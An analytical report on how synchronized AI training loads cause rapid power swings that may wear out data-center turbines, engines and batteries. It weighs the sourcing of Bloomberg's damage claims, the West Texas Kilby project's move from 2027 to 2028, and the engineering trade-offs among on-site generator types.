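# AI power swings in 2026: project delays, design changes and costs

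## What Bloomberg reported in August 2026, and who said it

An AI data center is a building or campus full of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The largest planned campuses need several gigawatts of electricity. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the demand of a city the size of Boston. Power swings are rapid drops and recoveries in a site's consumption while a company trains a model. Consumption can fall by a large fraction and recover within milliseconds to seconds, and this can repeat for weeks.

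On August 6, 2026, Bloomberg reporter Naureen Malik wrote in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that power swings were making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. Malik also reported that these problems were already delaying some AI sites or curtailing their operations. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia had been working on the problem by August 2025, when Choukse, Warrier and colleagues published *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*.

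### Why training makes the load swing

An ordinary data center serves millions of people who want different things at different times, such as a film, a bank balance or a grocery order. One server gets busy as another goes quiet, so total power use drifts over hours with users' habits. If the power use of each of N servers varies independently by a typical amount σ, the total varies by σ√N, compared with σN if they all vary in step. For 100,000 servers, the variation is about 316 times larger when they vary in step.

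A developer splits a training job over thousands of GPUs, which by design repeat the same steps in sync. Each GPU runs its own slice of the data forward through the model to get predictions, then works backward to calculate how the model's internal numbers should change. The chip draws close to its maximum power during this heavy arithmetic. The GPUs then exchange results so that all of them start the next round with the same updated model, and none can continue until the slowest has sent its results. During the exchange, the arithmetic units have little to do and power falls toward the idle level. The GPUs also wait together while the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the job can restart after a failure.

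According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of power supply for server racks, the power draw of an Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, drops by 80% almost instantly when it switches from computing to communicating. A job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings that repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds.

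*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes three load patterns: brief dips while the GPUs synchronize, bursts of computing with short idle gaps, and a sustained square wave that steps between a high level and a low one. The high phase can also include faster ripples, at 5 to 30 cycles a second. These profiles are representative rather than recorded, because real-world data on the fluctuations are scarce.

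In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe a 150 MW data center with about 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 GPUs. When most of the GPUs in a cluster work on a single pretraining job (the first and largest stage of training), the power fluctuations of individual chips add up to substantial swings for the whole site. The Meta engineers warn that these swings can threaten the stability of the grid and "may potentially damage the power delivery infrastructure". Their warning deserves weight because Meta runs this equipment and has no remedy to sell, though they don't describe any equipment that actually broke.

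### The damage reports

Malik's article describes broken machines. She interviewed more than three dozen power experts in the United States and Europe, including power suppliers, data center developers, grid operators, investors, insurers and regulators. Almost all of them told her that the physical stresses on the facilities were evident. The article names eleven of the experts. The others, at least two dozen, are cited only as "people" or not at all, and several of the most striking claims come from these unnamed sources.

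| What Malik reported | Who told her | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cranks broke off small gas engines that power data centers | Several people, unnamed | Which sites, which engines, how many |
| Gas turbines cracked at xAI's Colossus facility in Memphis, Tennessee | One person, unnamed | How many turbines, how badly, and what an inspection found |
| Turbines cracked at much smaller data centers in the UK | Andrew Cunningham, chief executive of GeoPura | Which sites, how many turbines |
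| Batteries that smooth the swings sometimes needed replacement within months or even weeks | The Uptime Institute, which advises on data center reliability, and unnamed people who work with operators | How often, and which kinds of battery |
| Cracks or wear can cause arc flashes, in which current jumps between conductors, and these may damage AI chips | Jennifer Scanlon, chief executive of the testing company UL Solutions | Whether this has happened: Scanlon described a hazard, not an incident |

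The claim about Colossus is the one most likely to be repeated, because xAI is famous and the site is huge, but it rests on one person whom Malik does not name. The same person said that the system at Colossus includes batteries to smooth the swings and protect the spinning turbines. This does not corroborate the cracks, since an operator has good reason to install batteries whether or not a turbine has failed. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, so there is no public confirmation or denial.

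Cunningham made a similar claim on the record, about unidentified sites. The report of broken cranks comes from more than one source, all anonymous. (A crank converts the back-and-forth motion of an engine's pistons into rotation. *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Bloomberg text, has "cracks" instead, which makes no sense in a sentence about parts that broke off.) Malik's opening sentence mentions cooling systems alongside batteries and generators, but no example of a damaged cooling system follows.

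Turbines crack for many reasons, including heat, frequent starts and manufacturing faults, and none of Malik's sources described an engineer's examination that traced a particular crack to power swings. The link is an inference, but the physics makes it a reasonable one. When the electrical load jumps, the extra torque acts on the generator's shaft at once, while the engine needs longer to burn more fuel, so the shaft twists and slows a little before it recovers. On a large grid thousands of generators share that jolt, but a few machines absorb all of it at a site with on-site generation (power plants built beside the data center, often without a grid connection).

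Even a modest stress can cause a crack if it is repeated often enough, a process engineers call high-cycle fatigue. An article in Power Magazine, a trade publication, says load swings at off-grid AI training sites frequently cause this fatigue in turbines, leading to costly repairs or unplanned downtime. Malik's sources make the same general claim less firmly. The Power Magazine article also recommends battery storage to fix the problem, so it comes from the same side of the market as much of the testimony in Malik's article.

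### Miller's comparison, and whose delay it was

In the Bloomberg article, Shannon Miller, founder and president of Mainspring Energy, which makes on-site generators, says that a gigawatt data center is equivalent to a city the size of Boston, and that half of this city can flicker on and off every few seconds. Malik paraphrases the remark instead of quoting it directly.

A rough calculation suggests that half is a fair figure for a bad case. In a planning comparison by Ardestani and colleagues, a 150 MW data center has room for about 108,000 H100 GPUs, which scales to 720,000 for a full gigawatt. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* puts the swing of one H100, measured at the grid, at 667 watts: 700 watts at full power, less about 100 watts at idle, divided by a power-supply efficiency of 0.90. At that rate, the gigawatt campus would swing by 480 MW if every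 GPU worked on one job in sync and nothing between the GPUs and the grid smoothed the load. A campus that runs several unrelated jobs would swing by less, and newer chips have different figures.

Miller's remark is about the size and speed of the swings, and she says nothing in the article about delays. Malik herself writes that reliability problems are delaying some facilities. The one named example comes from Chris James, chief executive of Joulent, which is developing a campus in West Texas where power delivery will begin in 2028 instead of 2027. When the trade publication Carrier Management ran the article a week later, the passage on James had new wording and a further statement from him, but Miller's sentence was the same.

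Miller has also discussed delays in Mainspring Energy's *In conversation*, an interview on the company's own website, where she says that a shortage of power stops AI companies from building faster. Her example is a customer whom the grid cannot reach for three years and whom Mainspring can supply within months. That delay comes from a slow grid connection, not from power swings. Saying that Miller thinks swings delay projects would wrongly combine her image with James's schedule.

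### Sellers among the witnesses

Five of the eleven people Malik names work for companies that sell to data centers with this problem. Miller's company sells generators. Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive, started Heron Power Electronics, which is developing equipment to manage power fluctuations for the servers Nvidia plans to release in 2027. Jon Parrella, who compared the swings to shifting a Ferrari from sixth gear straight to first, runs the energy-storage developer TerraFlow Energy. Cunningham's GeoPura supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth the power flow at some sites. Sreemant Roy, who warned that uncorrected swings could lead to blackouts, manages power-quality products at Schneider Electric, a large maker of electrical equipment.

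At least one of these companies, TerraFlow, had made its case publicly six weeks before Malik's article, in an opinion piece by its marketing chief for the trade publication Utility Dive. *The AI race will be won or lost on power infrastructure* (Simonian, 2026) argued that the power sector may be wrong to see generation as the bottleneck, and that how well the infrastructure performs may limit AI more. TerraFlow, a storage company, would benefit if buyers believed this.

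The sources' commercial interest does not make their testimony false. Companies that repair and stabilize power systems get the call when a turbine cracks, and a reporter who left them out would learn very little. But they have a reason to choose dramatic cases over typical ones, and they see a skewed sample, because a site whose generators run smoothly does not call a company like GeoPura. Cunningham may be right that turbines cracked at British data centers, but his account does not show how common such cracks are.

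People with nothing to gain from the claim say that large power swings exist. Meta's engineers describe them at their own site, and Microsoft and OpenAI put their names to a paper on how to stabilize them. Nvidia has, if anything, a reason to play the problem down, since its chips produce the swings. Yet Dion Harris, a senior director there, told Malik that the company began working more closely with power experts when it developed its Blackwell GPUs, first released in 2024. Amber Villegas-Williamson of the Uptime Institute, whose business is advice, said the problem shows up in the Middle East, Africa, Europe and the United States.

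The more specific claims have less support of this kind. No operator has confirmed a cracked turbine or a broken crank. Readers cannot judge what interest the person who spoke about Colossus might have, because they do not know whom that person works for. The same is true of the financier who told Malik that some data centers are running closer to 80% of the time than around the clock.

### A one-gigawatt example

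Miller's image can be illustrated with a hypothetical campus that continuously alternates between drawing 1,000 MW for five seconds and 500 MW for five seconds. This example gives a common measure for generators, batteries and grid rules. The load averages 750 MW and moves 250 MW to either side. Each full cycle lasts ten seconds, a frequency of 0.1 hertz (cycles per second), so the campus goes through 8,640 cycles a day and more than three million a year. Engineers usually begin to speak of high-cycle fatigue between 10,000 and 100,000 cycles. This campus would pass the lower mark in 28 hours and the upper one in less than twelve days. Whether any metal cracks depends on how much of each load change reaches the shaft.

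The depth of the swing follows Miller and is close to the 480 MW from the rough calculation above. The rhythm is on the slow side. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives a range of one to ten seconds for a single training iteration and puts the energy of the measured swings between 0.2 and 3 hertz.

The even split between high and low is harsher than typical training. The same paper assumes that GPUs compute for 80% of each cycle, which would lift the average load of the example to 900 MW. It would also weaken the rhythm that generators and the grid feel. For a load that steps up and down by ΔP and spends a share d of each cycle at the high level, the sine wave at the basic frequency has the amplitude

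$$A = \frac{2\,\Delta P}{\pi}\,\sin(\pi d)$$

With ΔP at 500 MW, an even split gives 318 MW and an 80% share gives 187 MW. A design that can handle the example at this frequency therefore has some margin for a more typical training run with power swings of the same size.

The power draw in the example never exceeds 1,000 MW. Baglino separately told Malik that AI's power draw sometimes exceeds a site's design capacity by up to 50%, which for a 1 GW campus would mean 1.5 GW for a split second. He did not name a site or give a measurement, and "design capacity" can mean several things.

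Meta's figures allow a partial check of Baglino's figure. In the planning tables of Ardestani and colleagues, a GB200 rack would draw about 72 kilowatts if every component hit its maximum at once, 47% more than the 49 kilowatts Meta set aside for it. An overshoot as large as the one Baglino described is therefore possible in theory for one rack, but it looks much less likely for a whole campus. Meta's engineers consider it highly unlikely that all components peak together. They also found that different GPUs and racks peak milliseconds apart even in synchronous training, which is enough to reduce a spike that lasts only a split second.

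Such a spike would not trip the main circuit breakers either, which Meta says can carry up to twice their rated load for about 30 seconds. But even a brief peak matters for the power electronics in a battery system, because their semiconductors can overheat within milliseconds.

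## The West Texas campus whose power slipped from 2027 to 2028

The campus that Chris James described is Project Kilby, a gas-fired power plant and a Microsoft data center planned for the desert near Pecos, in Reeves County, Texas. Quartz (2026) puts the site at more than 2,000 acres. *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (Blum, 2026) reports that the county has about 4,000 households and that the plant would generate enough electricity for more than 2 million homes, all of it for Microsoft. Much of the argument that power swings delay AI construction depends on this one project.

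Kilby began without a site or a customer. On January 28, 2025, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 announced that they would build gas plants beside data centers in the Southeast, Midwest or West (Chevron, 2025). They had reserved seven of GE Vernova's very large 7HA turbines. James, who founded Engine No. 1, was then its chief investment officer. Stan (2026), citing the news site Semafor in *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision*, reports that Joulent, the company James now runs, grew out of that firm.

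At an investor day that November, Chevron (2025) said that the first plant would be in West Texas, with 2.5 GW of generation and room to double. It was negotiating exclusively with a customer it did not name. The next spring, the companies confirmed that the customer was Microsoft, but they had no definitive agreement yet, according to Blum (2026) in *Microsoft and Chevron enter exclusivity deal on powering West Texas AI data center complex*.

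On June 22, 2026, Chevron (2026) announced that a subsidiary had signed a 20-year contract to supply Microsoft with power from a plant of about 2.67 GW. Large GE Vernova turbines will generate most of the power, and smaller machines from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, will generate the rest. In Chevron's *2026 2Q Earnings Conference Call Edited Transcript* (2026), Jeff Gustavson, who runs the company's New Energies business, described the contract as take-or-pay and the capacity as firm. Microsoft must therefore pay for the agreed amount whether or not it uses the power, and Chevron must have the capacity available whenever Microsoft wants it. Lee (2026) reported in *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* that the plant will not connect to the grid at first. Gustavson told Blum that it could join the Texas grid later, but that there was no urgency to do so.

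### The published start dates

The 2027 target was Chevron's own, and the company repeated it for more than a year.

| Date of statement | First power | Final investment decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | By the end of 2027 | No date | Chevron |
| November 2025 | 2027 | Early 2026, if a customer signed | Chevron |
| April 2026 | As early as late 2027 | No date | Blum |
| June 2026 | 2028 | By the end of 2026 | Chevron |
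| August 2026 | 2028, rising through 2031 | No date | Blum |
| October 2026 | By 2028 | Possibly 2027 | Stan |

The date therefore changed between April 1 and June 22, 2026, and the new date was public six weeks before Malik's article. Chevron did not call it a delay or give a reason for it, but James did give the reason in August.

The delay seems to be about one year, since early statements point to the end of 2027 and Quartz reported that power would start flowing in late 2028. The less precise "2028 instead of 2027" could mean a slip of anywhere from a few weeks to nearly two years.

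The final investment decision, when a company commits the money to build, also slipped. In November 2025 Chevron hoped to make it early in 2026, but by June it expected to make it by the end of the year. Both schedules leave a little under two years between the decision and first power, so the whole project moved back and construction did not visibly get longer. James could still be right, because much of the engineering on a power plant comes before the investment decision, and an extra year of it would delay both dates. However, a late customer would also delay both dates.

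### What James said, and how it changed

In the August 6 version, Malik paraphrased James as saying that the schedule included extra engineering time so that the campus could achieve the 99.999% reliability Microsoft required, and that power delivery would therefore begin in 2028 instead of 2027.

The version that Carrier Management ran on August 13 keeps the extra engineering time and the two dates but drops the 99.999% figure and Microsoft from the passage. It replaces them with a later statement from James: "Data centers and the power supply cannot be built independently." He added that the load, generation, storage, controls and grid connection all affect one another, and that projects will perform best if their developers deal with these interactions early instead of after construction.

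Carrier Management did not explain the change. James or Microsoft may have told Bloomberg that the figure was wrong, in which case the original reason for the delay no longer holds. It would still hold if one of them had only objected to seeing a contract term in print. An editor may also have preferred a direct quotation to a paraphrase. Chevron promises reliable and firm power in its own announcements but gives no percentage, so the only source for Kilby's 99.999% figure is one paraphrase that the later version left out.

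James doesn't blame power swings in either version. Malik makes that connection by using his account as the first example in her passage on reliability problems. She interviewed him and may have heard more than she printed. His later statement also partly supports her, since a perfectly steady load would need much less coordination with storage and controls. But James includes the grid connection in his list, and Kilby will start without one, so the statement reads more like general advice about AI campuses than a history of this project.

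James is in a good position to know why his schedule changed, but he also has a reason to prefer this explanation. Taking an extra year to get reliability right sounds better to the next customer than being delayed because the first customer signed late.

### Five nines without a grid

Availability of 99.999%, which engineers call "five nines", allows about 5.3 minutes without power a year, compared with 8.8 hours at 99.9%. Over the 20-year Microsoft contract, five nines would allow a total of about 105 minutes.

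No single gas turbine comes close to this, because every turbine has to stop for inspections and repairs. A plant reaches high availability by having more machines than it needs. Suppose that five equal turbines can carry the full load, that each turbine is out of service for a share q of the time, and that outages are independent. With s spare machines, the plant falls short whenever more than s of its 5 + s turbines are out at once. The share of time in which this happens is

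$$U = \sum_{j=s+1}^{5+s} \binom{5+s}{j}\, q^{\,j}\,(1-q)^{5+s-j}$$

With q at 3%, an assumption chosen for illustration, the results are as follows.

| Spare turbines | Time short of full power per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52 days |
| 1 | 109 hours |
| 2 | 7.6 hours |
| 3 | 27 minutes |
| 4 | 1.5 minutes |

Under these assumptions, a plant that needs five turbines has to own nine to reach 99.999% availability. A real operator can do better by scheduling maintenance so that planned outages don't overlap. Even so, the requirement is expensive for an isolated plant like Kilby, because its owners have to buy all of the reserve themselves. An ordinary data center gets most of its reserve from the grid, where many other power stations can cover for one that fails, and keeps backup generators for the rare occasions when the grid goes down.

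It is unclear how much reserve they have bought. Microsoft says the campus will add about 2 GW to its data center capacity, according to the trade publication Chemical Processing. The 2.67 GW of generation appears to exceed that by a third. But if Microsoft's figure covers only the computing equipment, cooling and other needs would use up part of that margin, perhaps most of it. The 99.999% target is also much easier for the power plant to meet if batteries and backup generators inside the data center count toward it, and it is unclear from Malik's paraphrase whether they do.

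The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that outages are independent. The turbines at an isolated plant share a fuel supply, a control system and a single customer, whose power swings wear all the running machines at once. If one of five running turbines trips, the other four and any batteries must pick up a fifth of the load within seconds. A cold spare turbine is of little help, because starting it takes several minutes, which could use up the whole year's allowed downtime.

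A developer who promises five nines to an AI training campus therefore has to deal with the power swings, even if he doesn't mention them to a reporter. If James's first explanation is accurate, the swings were probably part of the extra work, but their share of it is unknown. Even with a steady load, an isolated plant would need spare machines, backup controls and extensive testing to reach five nines.

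Five nines is also an incomplete target for this kind of customer because it limits the total time without power but not the number of interruptions. Three hundred one-second outages a year would satisfy it, though a single one could stop a training job and send it back to its last checkpoint. A contract that protects AI training would have to limit short disturbances too, and neither company has published such terms.

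### Other explanations for the lost year

Microsoft signed later than Chevron had planned. In November 2025, Chevron made its investment decision "contingent on securing a long-term offtake agreement", meaning a customer's commitment to buy the power. It hoped to decide early in 2026. On its earnings call of May 1, 2026, Chevron was still assuring investors that the deal could meet both Microsoft's expectations on price and its own on returns. The companies signed the contract in late June. Because Chevron wouldn't commit money without a customer, signing one several months late was enough to delay the project, even if the engineering was simple.

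This explanation may overlap with James's. Buyers and sellers of power negotiate over reliability, and each additional nine of reliability raises the cost of the plant and so the price of its power. The two companies may have needed until June partly because Microsoft wanted more reliability than the original design offered. The published dates fit that explanation, but they fit an ordinary disagreement about price equally well.

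Turbine supply is a less likely cause. Chevron joined the long queue for large gas turbines early. In March 2025 its chief executive, Mike Wirth, told an energy conference that deliveries should begin in 2026 and that power would reach the market in late 2027, S&P Global reported. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, put the first deliveries in late 2026. That left about a year to install, connect and test the first machines, so the 2027 target had little slack from the start. Nothing in Chevron's public statements suggests that GE Vernova fell behind. When Gustavson told investors in July 2026 that turbine availability was tight, he was talking about future projects, as the Chevron transcript shows.

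The equipment list may point to a redesign. In January 2025 and April 2026, Chevron's partners and the press mentioned only the seven GE Vernova turbines. The smaller Solar Turbines machines first appear in the June announcement, along with the new start date and an increase in capacity from 2.5 to 2.67 GW. Blum identifies them as several Titan 350 units. At roughly 38 MW each, four or five would account for the extra 170 MW. Small turbines let an operator add reserve capacity in finer steps than another large one would, and a stricter reliability requirement might prompt that kind of change. This is modest support for James, because the 2.5 GW may have been a round number and Chevron hasn't explained why it added the smaller units.

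S&P Global rated the seven large turbines at 550 MW each, or 3.85 GW together, close to the "up to four" gigawatts of the original plan. By November 2025 the West Texas project was down to 2.5 GW, perhaps because Chevron had decided to hold some turbines in reserve or to leave out the steam turbines that can generate additional power from the hot exhaust. Chevron was still aiming for 2027 at that point, so the reduction did not cause the delay to 2028.

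The construction contracts also took a long time. In November 2025 Gustavson listed the selection of a construction contractor among the early steps that gave Chevron confidence in the project. Nearly eleven months later the developers were still finishing the contracts, though Michael Wortley, Joulent's new chief financial officer, told Semafor that they were days or a couple of weeks from signing, according to Stan. The project's delay may have held up the contracts, since a developer has little reason to sign with a builder before the customer has signed and the design is final.

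### The Texas permit freeze

In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centers in Texas. The pause did not affect campuses with their own power plants, such as Kilby, and Gustavson told Blum that the state had clearly asked developers to bring their own power. In September Abbott ordered a stop to all new environmental permits for data centers until the state's grid and water agencies finish audits. Stan reports that this order also covers projects that generate their own electricity.

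Chevron published the 2028 date about three months before Abbott's order, so the freeze cannot have caused the move from 2027. It could still cause a second delay. Semafor reported on October 1 that the final investment decision might slip from the end of 2026 into 2027. Daniel Droog, Chevron's vice president for power solutions, acknowledged "some slowdown or potential delay" from permitting and regulation for AI projects across Texas, but said Kilby was still on track to produce power by 2028. Early earthworks had begun, and Wortley expected the project to get its permits.

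Droog's date is believable if the freeze is short. A decision in spring 2027 would leave about 20 months until the end of 2028, close to what Chevron allowed in its November 2025 plan. Starting early in 2028 would be much harder, and if the freeze lasted through 2027, even a start by the end of 2028 would be unlikely.

Chevron gave no new start date on its third-quarter earnings call, according to the summary in AlphaSense's *Chevron Corporation Earnings* (2026). Management described the project as it had before and said that expanding it would depend on permitting. It also promised more detail on 2027 spending in December, after a board meeting. Those figures may show whether Chevron still expects to commit to Kilby soon, since its chief financial officer, Eimear Bonner, said in July that the company's long-term spending range already includes the project.

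### Other late projects

Kilby appears to be the only named project whose developer has given a reason for delay that anyone has connected to power swings. It is an unusual example because the plant does not exist yet, while the other problems in Malik's article involve machines that broke or wore out. Kilby's developers say they took more time to prevent unreliability. No named data center has opened late because swings damaged its equipment.

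Developers usually blame late data centers on more familiar problems than power swings, such as shortages of workers and equipment, slow permits and opposition from residents. The large Texas campuses fit this pattern better than they fit an explanation based on power swings. Blum reports that three of them, Fermi's Project Matador, Pacifico Energy's GW Ranch and Energy Abundance's Data City, have no customers yet. OpenAI's Stargate campus is moving more slowly than planned, for reasons Blum doesn't give. Gustavson told investors in July that few of the announced projects of this kind had secured long-term customers, and that Kilby was the only one at multi-gigawatt scale. He was promoting his own project, but the three campuses without customers support his claim. Public opposition matters too. Stan reports that before the November 2026 elections, candidates from both parties in Texas called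 for tighter rules on data centers' water use.

These ordinary causes are easier to document than damage from power swings. A governor's order is public, a missing customer is hard to hide, and a listed company has to tell investors when it expects to spend their money. An operator whose turbines crack during testing can announce a later opening date without giving the cause, and has good reasons to keep it from customers and lenders. The lack of other named cases is therefore only weak evidence that power swings rarely cause delays.

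## Design changes in on-site gas generation

A campus that starts without a grid connection, as Kilby will, has to absorb every power swing with its own equipment. Many developers have chosen the same arrangement. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters*, Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site AI power. They expect about 3 GW of computing capacity in the United States to run on such plants by the end of 2026. They also report that design and uptime questions are slowing some final investment decisions, but they don't say which.

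### What a sudden load change does to a generator

In a gas generator, an engine or turbine turns a heavy shaft, and the electrical load acts as a brake on it. When the two forces balance, the shaft turns at a constant speed, which holds the frequency of the current at 60 Hz in North America. When a training job pauses, the load drops within milliseconds, but the generator is still burning fuel for the old load. The surplus energy speeds up the shaft, and the frequency rises. The governor, which regulates the shaft's speed, cuts the fuel, but it needs time to detect the change and move the valves. When the GPUs resume computing, the extra load draws on the shaft's kinetic energy, and the shaft slows down until more fuel has burned.

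Before the governor reacts, the frequency changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{\Delta P}{S}\times\frac{f_0}{2H}$$

ΔP is the power step, S is the rating of the running generators, and f₀ is the nominal frequency. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds that the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full rated power.

The hypothetical one-gigawatt campus alternates between 1,000 MW and 500 MW every five seconds, so each change is a 500 MW step. On 1 GW of 60 Hz generation with an inertia constant of five seconds, that step initially changes the frequency by 0.5 × 60 / 10 = 3 Hz per second. A 50 MW step on the same plant changes it by 0.3 Hz per second.

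*Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) sets 1.5 Hz as the largest frequency deviation that turbine blades should have to tolerate. Without a governor, the 500 MW step would reach that limit in half a second and the 50 MW step in five seconds. A governor can respond usefully within five seconds, but half a second is very little time to halve a turbine's output. The shafts can't absorb the swings alone either, because if the turbines ran steadily at the 750 MW average, the frequency would sweep through a 7.5 Hz range in every cycle.

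Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) simulated a milder case in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*. They scaled the power profile of one Nvidia GB200 machine up to a 300 MW site with swings of about 100 MW, supplied by gas turbines rated at 40 megavolt-amperes (roughly 40 MW) each. Eight turbines had just enough capacity for the peak, but the frequency stayed off target for long periods and reached 61.5 Hz, the limit that Hossain and colleagues use. Adding two turbines improved the result, but Ghosh and colleagues still advise against running an off-grid AI site on turbines alone unless software or the chips themselves smooth the load.

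### How repeated swings fatigue metal

A turbine and its generator form a row of heavy rotors, joined by shaft sections that behave like stiff springs. The rotors can twist back and forth against one another at certain natural frequencies, which *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026) puts at 5 to over 30 Hz. If the load fluctuates at one of these frequencies, each fluctuation adds to the twisting. The twisting fades slowly, with time constants of 4 to 30 seconds according to Hossain and colleagues, so on the example campus the load would often step again before the shaft had settled from the previous step.

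Steel can withstand small stress cycles almost indefinitely, but above a threshold called the endurance limit, each cycle uses up a little of the metal's life until a crack forms. Hossain and colleagues calculated how far a generator's output can fluctuate before any shaft section crosses that threshold. At the most sensitive frequencies, the limits for their two modeled machines were 1.02% and 1.17% of the generator's rating. An older guide from an IEEE working group treats sudden changes of up to 50% as safe, but it covers isolated events, such as switching a transmission line. Using a fatigue calculation, Hossain's team predicted that a shaft section would break in another modeled generator when the fluctuation reached three times that machine's limit.

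Tesla paid for this research, two of its engineers co-wrote it, and the company sells batteries that would help a site meet such a strict limit. The method is also deliberately cautious, since it adds up fluctuations at different frequencies as if they always peaked together. But the mechanism is well established. Resonance between the electrical network and a turbine shaft broke the shaft at the Mohave power plant in Laughlin, Nevada, in 1970 and again in 1971.

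The example campus's power swings are large but slow, and the amplitude of a square wave's components is inversely proportional to their frequency. The component at 0.1 Hz has an amplitude of 318 MW, while those near 20 Hz have about 1.6 MW each, or 0.16% of the plant's rating, which is below the 1% limit. The swings therefore mainly disturb the plant's electrical frequency and the temperature of its hot parts. A ripple of only 10 or 20 MW could do more damage to the shafts if it came at the wrong frequency.

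Holbrook and colleagues describe something similar at xAI's Colossus 1, where the load jittered by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. They write that such oscillations make the shafts twist back and forth and shorten their life. This would fit the cracked turbines that one of Malik's sources described, though Holbrook and colleagues don't mention cracks or say who measured the jitter.

*DC-TORQ* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the surrounding electrical network changes both the frequency at which a turbine's shaft twists and how quickly the twisting fades. The same turbine could be safe at one site and at risk at another, so an operator cannot rely on a catalog of dangerous frequencies. Power swings therefore add engineering time to a project, because each design needs its own study.

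Temperature changes cause a separate kind of fatigue. When the fuel flow changes, the surface of a blade or combustor warms or cools faster than the metal underneath. The two layers expand by different amounts, which strains the metal. Thousands of repetitions can crack even parts that never carry the shaft's torque.

### How the generator types compare

Published ramp rates describe how fast an operator can raise or lower a machine's output in a controlled way. They don't give the largest sudden step the machine can survive, and a governor can briefly change fuel flow faster than the published rate. Even so, they show that most machines are far too slow to follow a training job's power swings. The ramp rates in the table come from the industry experience of Ghosh, who works for the engineering firm Black & Veatch, and colleagues. For linear generators, the main source is an interview with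 Shannon Miller in MCJ's *How Mainspring Energy Turns Fuel Into Power Without Combustion* (2026).

| Generator | Size of one unit | Speed of response | Consequence for a 50% load step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbine | About 400 MW | Best at steady output, according to Miller | Heavy rotors slow the frequency change, but fuel follows late |
| Small turbine | 30–60 MW | 10–15% of full load a minute | Three to five minutes to follow by normal ramping |
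| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | More than 100% a minute | Less than 30 seconds |
| Solid-oxide fuel cell | Modular | Slow; supercapacitors respond first | Depends on the size of the supercapacitors |
| Linear generator | 0.25 MW | Fast, according to Miller, who gives no figure | Unknown |

Piston engines respond faster than other conventional machines, but even they can't follow a five-second pause by normal ramping. They also tend to store less energy in their rotating parts. With an inertia constant of 1.5 seconds, which is plausible for an engine plant, the 500 MW step would move the frequency at 10 Hz per second instead of 3, leaving the plant less time to correct it.

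A fuel cell makes electricity through a chemical reaction and has no shaft to twist. The reaction cannot speed up quickly, so each jump in demand has to be covered by supercapacitors, which store a small amount of energy and release it very fast. Holbrook and colleagues estimate from industry contacts that Bloom Energy, the main supplier, installs about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. At that ratio, the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors. The largest existing installation the researchers know of has 58 MW.

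Sites without spinning machines also have a safety problem. During a short circuit, an engine or turbine delivers five to ten times its rated current, which trips the circuit breakers. Fuel cells and batteries deliver only 1.2 to 2 times their rated current, which may be too little to trip a conventional breaker reliably.

### Mainspring's linear generators

Miller's company builds a generator in which fuel and air enter a chamber between two long tubes that carry magnets. The tubes compress the mixture until it reacts without a flame. The rising pressure pushes the tubes apart, which moves the magnets through copper coils and generates a current. The tubes then return and compress the next batch of fuel and air, with no rotating shaft involved. Power electronics convert the output into the steady alternating current that the site needs.

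The reaction runs at a lower temperature than a flame, so it forms very little of the nitrogen oxides that complicate air permits. The machine can run on natural gas, biogas, propane or hydrogen without new hardware. Miller told MCJ that it is more efficient than a 100 MW turbine and starts and stops faster than a solid-oxide fuel cell, but these are a maker's claims about its own product and a competitor's. Because the machine has no rotating shaft, it avoids the torsional damage described above but provides little inertia. Its current passes through electronics, so it probably has the same difficulty with short circuits as a battery.

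Miller says that a customer with 50 MW of the machines would very probably have 48 MW available at any one time, which requires at least 192 of the 200 units to be running. If each unit is out of service 3% of the time, as in the earlier turbine calculation, the plant would have 48 MW available only about 85% of the time. At 1%, that rises to 99.98%. Her claim therefore depends on how reliable each unit is, which she doesn't state.

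Small units make high availability much cheaper. If each unit is out of service 3% of the time and outages are independent, a 50 MW plant with 200 small units needs 20 spares, or 10% extra capacity, to have full power 99.999% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the plant with five large turbines needs four spares, or 80% extra.

Mainspring has little experience at the scale of the largest campuses. In spring 2025, Latitude Media reported that the company's first AI data center would open that summer at an undisclosed location, running only on linear generators, without diesel backup. The customer planned to expand in steps of 25 to 50 MW. As of June 2026, most customers were still installing their machines or waiting for a grid connection, according to Miller.

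A one-gigawatt campus would need 4,000 of Mainspring's linear generators. According to S&P Global (2025), the company was expanding its factory in Monterrey, Mexico, to 325 MW a year. At that rate, the order would take the factory's entire output for about three years. A second plant near Pittsburgh could add up to 1,000 units a year, but in 2025 it depended on a federal grant that had stalled. Miller describes a more modest role for linear generators at the biggest sites, where a large turbine plant carries the steady load and they handle the changes.

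### What developers are changing

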